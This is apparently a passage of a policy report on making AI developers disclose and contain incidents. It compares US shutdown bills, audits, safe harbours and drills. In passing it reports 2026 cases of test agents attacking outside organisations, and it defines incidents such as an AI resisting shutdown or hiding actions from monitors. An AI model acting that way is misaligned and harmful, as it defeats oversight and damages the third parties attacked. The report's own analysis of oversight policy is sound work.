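A regulator with the power to demand documents could search the records of a testing firm like Irregular for failures its clients never disclosed. Many other incidents would still become known only if a developer chose to reveal them. Developers have several reasons to stay silent, and a policy that removes one can strengthen another. For example, forcing developers to publish every warning would help inattentive customers, but in Ding's model it would also speed up the race with rivals.

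### Requiring a shutdown control from everyone

A law requiring every developer to provide a shutdown control would stop customers from reading the control as a sign of danger, because they can do so only if some developers lack one.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system or moving customers to an earlier version.

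The bill covers AI systems that took more than \$100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that spends billions on its models but sells little access to them could fall below the revenue threshold. Smaller companies could still choose whether to have a shutdown control, so having one could remain a danger signal among them.

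The department could fine a company up to \$2 million for each day of a violation, and ten times as much if the company disobeyed an emergency order. A company that filed a report 30 days late could therefore be fined up to \$60 million, more than three times the maximum a toy maker faces for a related series of violations.

But a developer that hosts its own models almost certainly has the four capabilities already. Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw two models from everyone. The bill does not mention monitoring agents inside a developer's own network or revoking passwords that an agent has stolen, even though developers seem weakest at containment. It also does not require drills. The department could investigate a company at any time, but its only required check that a shutdown works would come after it had ordered one.

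Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. These incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does \$100 million of damage. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the breach that preceded the bill began inside a test of an unreleased model.

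Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 began in tests, so the bill's exclusion for testing could have kept many of them out of the government's records. A developer would have a reasonable argument for not reporting even an attack on another company's servers, because the bill does not define "other structured testing". A regulator might reply that such an attack is no longer part of a test, but the bill mentions "a controlled environment" only in its definition of red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack.

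On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its duties increase with a company's revenue and spending on AI.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Requires companies to have a shutdown control | Yes | Not explicitly |
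| Who can order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What the order can stop | Inference, user access or the whole system | Development, deployment or internal use |
| How long the order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
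| Highest civil penalty for defying an order | \$20 million a day | \$10 million per violation per day |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in property damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act before any incident, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to wait for a covered incident, though not necessarily a harmful one. But the FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require shutdown controls, so the government might order a developer to stop a model and then discover that the developer did not know where all the copies were running. A law that combined the Kill Switch Act's requirement to have controls with the FRONTIER Act's power over internal models would be stronger than either bill.

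The FRONTIER Act would also cover more incidents, because developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt nobody. The 72-hour reporting period would begin when a developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer could not postpone the deadline by taking longer to reach a conclusion. This is closer to the rule for toy makers than the one for carmakers.

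Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the new Congress starts in January 2027, but Lieu will then be in the Democratic leadership and could reintroduce his.

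### Turning claims into tests

Once every developer must have a shutdown control, having one no longer distinguishes well-prepared developers from badly prepared ones. Customers and regulators would need to know how well each developer's control works.

The European Union already demands such proof from important financial firms. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms that regulators select must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. In an equivalent test for AI, evaluators might place a misbehaving agent in a developer's network without telling the staff on duty. The evaluators could measure how long the staff took to notice the agent, how long they then took to stop it, and whether they found every copy, which is the part OpenAI would have failed in July.

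Neither bill in Congress explicitly requires a drill like this. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would make large developers publish a framework that covers how they respond to incidents, and regulators could require a drill when they set the framework's minimum requirements.

The main American commitment to outside checks is currently the White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord reflects the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The vice president praised this approach at the launch, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

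The accord had no deadlines until December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

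The companies will choose their auditors in December, a month before the standards for the controls are due, so the auditors will not know how demanding the work is when they take the job. A company could also pick an auditor that it expects to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and could gain from stricter rules, but this is still the right question to ask.

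An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on this problem. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit whatever the true level. Esther Duflo and other economists worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. Auditors in that group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than assessing containment, but an auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest.

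The FRONTIER Act gets some things right. It would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result. But a company that promised little in its framework would pass easily unless the government's minimum requirements were demanding.

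The largest developers, those with more than \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The verifier would have to describe any limits on what it could see, such as those OpenAI set for its outside investigators after the July breach.

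A verifier could lose its licence if models it assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. That gives it a reason to report weaknesses, perhaps including trivial ones. Liability would be a weaker deterrent because, according to PolicyRisk, the bill gives verifiers immunity. Developers would still select and pay verifiers, and the Gujarat results suggest that the government should instead assign them and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute.

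### Reporting without informing rivals

A developer will report more readily if the rivals it fears cannot read the report. Ding's model predicts this for AI, and Cho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about confidential investigations of cars.

Both bills would restrict access to reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reporting incidents, open to the public as well as developers, and limit access to officials who need the information. Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Starting by January 2028, Congress and the president would get an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information, but the reporting section does not require anyone to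 publish it.

Ding's channel works because the warning reaches people who can fix the problem, but these provisions leave out that step. Under the FRONTIER Act's reporting section, the government must review each incident report but need not warn anyone else. Suppose a regulator had learned from one developer that Irregular's tests were exposing models to the internet. The regulator could have told Irregular's other clients to check their own tests without naming the developer that reported the fault. If it had just filed the report away, confidentiality would have kept the information from the companies that most needed it.

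Anonymous summaries are also hard to write when the industry has so few companies. If a summary mentioned an agent that attacked a software library, informed readers could probably guess whose agent it was. If it mentioned thousands of research agents, rivals would learn something about the scale of a competitor's work. The regulator could avoid most of this by publishing numbers each year and holding back descriptions until they no longer revealed much about current research. The numbers could show how many incidents developers had reported, how long they had taken to notice them and how many led to an order.

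Developers would want to redact some of the information they still had to publish. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but a developer would have to explain what kind of material it had removed and why, and give the government an unredacted copy. A separate clause mentions sending only the redacted version of the annual audit, which looks like a drafting inconsistency and would weaken the safeguard if it remained. Without an unredacted copy, the government could not judge whether redactions like those in METR's November assessment of Anthropic were necessary.

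### Making it cheaper to admit a failure

Even if rivals never see a developer's report, the regulator that receives it can use it against the developer. Aviation authorities faced the same problem with pilots and airlines, and addressed it with safe harbours.

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach to the airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped an accident on the same approach. United had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set one up and asked NASA to run it, so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details from reports and sends out alerts about hazards. If a pilot reports an accidental violation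 within ten days, the FAA generally will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can avoid a fine if it reports an accidental violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. This is the closer model for AI developers, but a version of the pilots' system could also help. Under such a system, an OpenAI engineer who thought colleagues were wrong to let the test continue on 27 June could have reported it without waiting for the company to decide whether to report.

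A simple condition shows how a safe harbour interacts with penalties. Let $R$ be what a developer loses by reporting an incident, $H$ what it loses if someone exposes the incident after the developer has hidden it, and $p$ the probability of exposure. The developer does better by reporting if

$$R < pH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{R}{H}.$$

Suppose that reporting would cost a developer \$40 million and exposure would cost it \$150 million. The developer reports only if exposure is at least 27% likely. A safe harbour that reduces the cost of reporting to \$15 million would lower this threshold to 10%. Doubling the cost of exposure to \$300 million without a safe harbour would lower it to 13%, and the two policies together would lower it to 5%. Whistleblower protection also helps by making exposure more likely.

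Heavier penalties for concealing incidents give developers a reason to avoid learning about them, because a developer can be guilty of hiding an incident only if it knows about it. A safe harbour instead makes developers less reluctant to learn about incidents, because it reduces the legal risk of reporting them.

The AI Kill Switch Act offers only limited leniency to companies that disclose their own violations. Officials setting a penalty would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed its violation, and a minor violation corrected by the company within 30 days would not count. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section offers no comparable leniency. The act would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive the confidential reports and sue over violations of that section. Fifteen attorneys general had already told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, so developers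 might hesitate to be candid in reports that attorneys general would read.

Lawmakers could borrow from a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which keeps the reports themselves out of evidence in court. Victims can still sue, and can get the underlying facts in other ways. For AI, this protection could also depend on the developer promptly telling every organisation attacked by its model. Neither bill's reporting duty would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

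The aviation programmes show that people will use a safe harbour. They are weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, since flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. A safe harbour could also reward carelessness if a company could repeat the same failure without being fined. The FAA limits pilots to one use of the waiver in five years. A developer with thousands of agents would probably need a different limit, perhaps losing protection if it had not made the repairs it promised last time.

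### A duty to look for trouble

Reporting rules do not apply to incidents that a developer has not noticed, and in 2026 developers generally took longer to find incidents than to disclose them once found. A look-back duty would address this. When one developer reported a new kind of failure, the regulator would order the others to search their records for it by a fixed date. Aviation regulators issue similar orders, called airworthiness directives, which can require every owner of an aircraft model to inspect a part that failed on one aircraft.

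In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered attacks on real organisations by searching old records, which is strong evidence that such searches work. No legal order required them to search, so a developer that would rather not know could have declined or deleted its records. A look-back duty would therefore need a rule on how long developers keep logs of what their agents do. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve this data only after an emergency order, which would be too late for an incident that nobody had noticed. Keeping logs for longer would also mean storing more private data from customers who use the agents.

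A duty to disclose test results can discourage developers from testing, as in the running example. Regulators can prevent this by requiring the tests, though Polinsky and Shavell doubted that regulators know enough to write good test rules. A shutdown rule could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying only the outcome, such as stopping a hidden agent, and letting evaluators choose the method.

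Courts could reinforce the duty by treating developers as if they knew whatever a reasonable test would have revealed. If this added 10 to the expected costs of a developer that skipped testing, the developer would gain from running any test that cost less than 10. Judges often consult published standards to decide what was reasonable, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have the government publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. Without a standard, a court might conclude after every accident that the missing test had been obvious. Liability would also do little about the worst disasters, because their costs could exceed everything the developer owns.

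More testing creates its own risk, because most of the attacks that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during tests of their models' hacking ability. A law that doubled the number of these tests without improving containment could cause more incidents than it uncovered. Developers should probably check that a test environment has no route to the internet before any law requires them to run more tests in it.

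### Getting the attention of people who can respond

Even a developer that has been tested thoroughly gains little from its results if nobody with influence reads them. A standard summary could state how long the developer took to cut off a customer and to halt a hidden agent, what share of simulated attacks its monitors caught, and when it last held an unannounced drill. Chile's food labels suggest that developers would do just enough to avoid a bad mark, and mostly where improvement was cheap.

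Large buyers could make the summary matter sooner than individual customers would. A government that bought only from developers with recent drill results would need only a few experts to read them, and a developer would have little reason to build a separate system for other customers. California's phone law had this kind of national effect. States could probably set such purchasing rules even if Congress restricted their other powers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but Rep. Trahan's office lists state procurement rules among the exceptions.

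Securities regulators could also require listed companies to tell investors about containment failures and to describe each year how they prepare for them. A similar rule already covers cyberattacks. Since December 2023, US listed companies have generally had to disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The study of US mines suggests that giving investors safety information can reduce injuries.

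A rule that let companies decide what is material would repeat a weakness of the cyberattack rule. Companies might also respond with generic warnings. Anthropic cautioned in its September 2026 filing for a public share offering that AI may pose existential risks to humanity. Such a warning protects a company against investors who later complain that they weren't informed, but it doesn't show how quickly the company could stop an agent. A required drill result would be much harder to replace with generic wording.

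### What current laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down a covered model fully before they could start training it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not require shutdown controls. It does require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Any frontier developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to \$1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymized annual summaries of the incidents.

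SB 53 leaves out most near misses, because a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A developer can also comply without rehearsing the response its framework describes.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. The act does not require a shutdown control or a drill either.

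The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override the California and New York laws in the areas it covers. The proposal Trahan summarized in November would instead preserve state laws that protect people more and replace weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal rules.

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

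- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Companies that sign the code also agree to withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep its risks acceptable. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, and the code does not require a timed shutdown drill. The Act does require something like a stop button for "high-risk" systems, including some that employers use to screen job applicants. That duty does not apply until December 2027, and it concerns a person's control over one system, not a developer's ability to contain its own research agents.

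### Objections and replies

Governments could abuse a power to shut down AI systems, for example by threatening a company that had criticised them. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The lack of a shutdown law did not prevent the government's June order against Anthropic, so a good statute would limit the power as well as grant it.

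The FRONTIER Act is better on this point. Its orders would expire and would have to state the conditions for ending them, and the government would have to justify them if the company asked for a hearing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only federal route to restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still restrict a model on other grounds, so the Act would not rule out every order like the one in June.

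Under both bills, the government would order a shutdown and the company's own staff would carry it out, using controls that mostly exist already. Security specialists may object that a mandatory shutdown control gives attackers a new target, but that objection would be stronger if the government could trigger a shutdown directly. The bigger new target could be the regulator's collection of confidential reports, which might describe weaknesses at every leading developer. Regulators could reduce the damage from a theft by asking for less technical detail in writing and inspecting the rest at the company's offices.

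A shutdown could also interrupt hospitals, banks and other organisations that depend on a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It would also require orders to be proportionate and the company to notify affected users where practicable. These provisions help only if customers have a backup. Drills could include moving a few willing customers to an older model, which would show whether the backup works before an emergency. If the risk of disruption were enough to rule out requiring a control, developers would become harder to regulate as more people came to depend on them.

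Companies may meet any of these requirements only on paper, as Knight Capital did when it reviewed its trading controls. Surprise tests are the best protection against this, since a company cannot pass one by signing a certificate. They cost more than certificates and can disrupt legitimate work, which is a reason to apply them only to the few largest developers.

When oversight is confidential, the public also cannot tell whether a regulator acts on the reports it receives or just files them away. Candid reporting requires some secrecy, but lawmakers can still supervise the regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to report to Congress on each emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office check every year whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. Neither would reveal that a regulator had received a serious report and decided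 not to act, so Congress's auditors should also be able to read a sample of the reports the regulator receives.

The UK government has rejected a kill switch. One would be less useful to Britain than to the United States, because American companies run most frontier models and many of their servers are outside British territory. The government could still require tests and prompt reports as a condition of selling AI services to its public bodies, without taking the power to turn a model off.

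| Policy | Cause of silence it addresses | Supporting evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown controls for every large developer | Danger signal | Mostly theory; the five industries examined earlier contain no clear case of the signal | Companies list easy controls and neglect containment |
| Surprise drills and independent audits | Claims that nobody can check | The Gujarat experiment on auditors | Developers prepare for the test instead of the emergency |
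| Confidential reports with public summaries | Fear of rivals | Ding's model, and a similar result for car recalls | The public cannot judge the regulator |
| Safe harbours for prompt reports | Fear of liability | Aviation, where people use them but their effect on accidents is uncertain | Careless companies may escape fines |
| Duties to test and search old records | Strategic ignorance | Anthropic's and OpenAI's searches in 2026 | Badly contained tests can cause new incidents |
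| Liability for harm that a test would have revealed | Strategic ignorance | Theory | Courts may judge with hindsight |
| Standard measures, procurement rules and investor reports | Inattention | Chile's food labels and the study of US mines | Developers aim for the pass mark or publish generic warnings |
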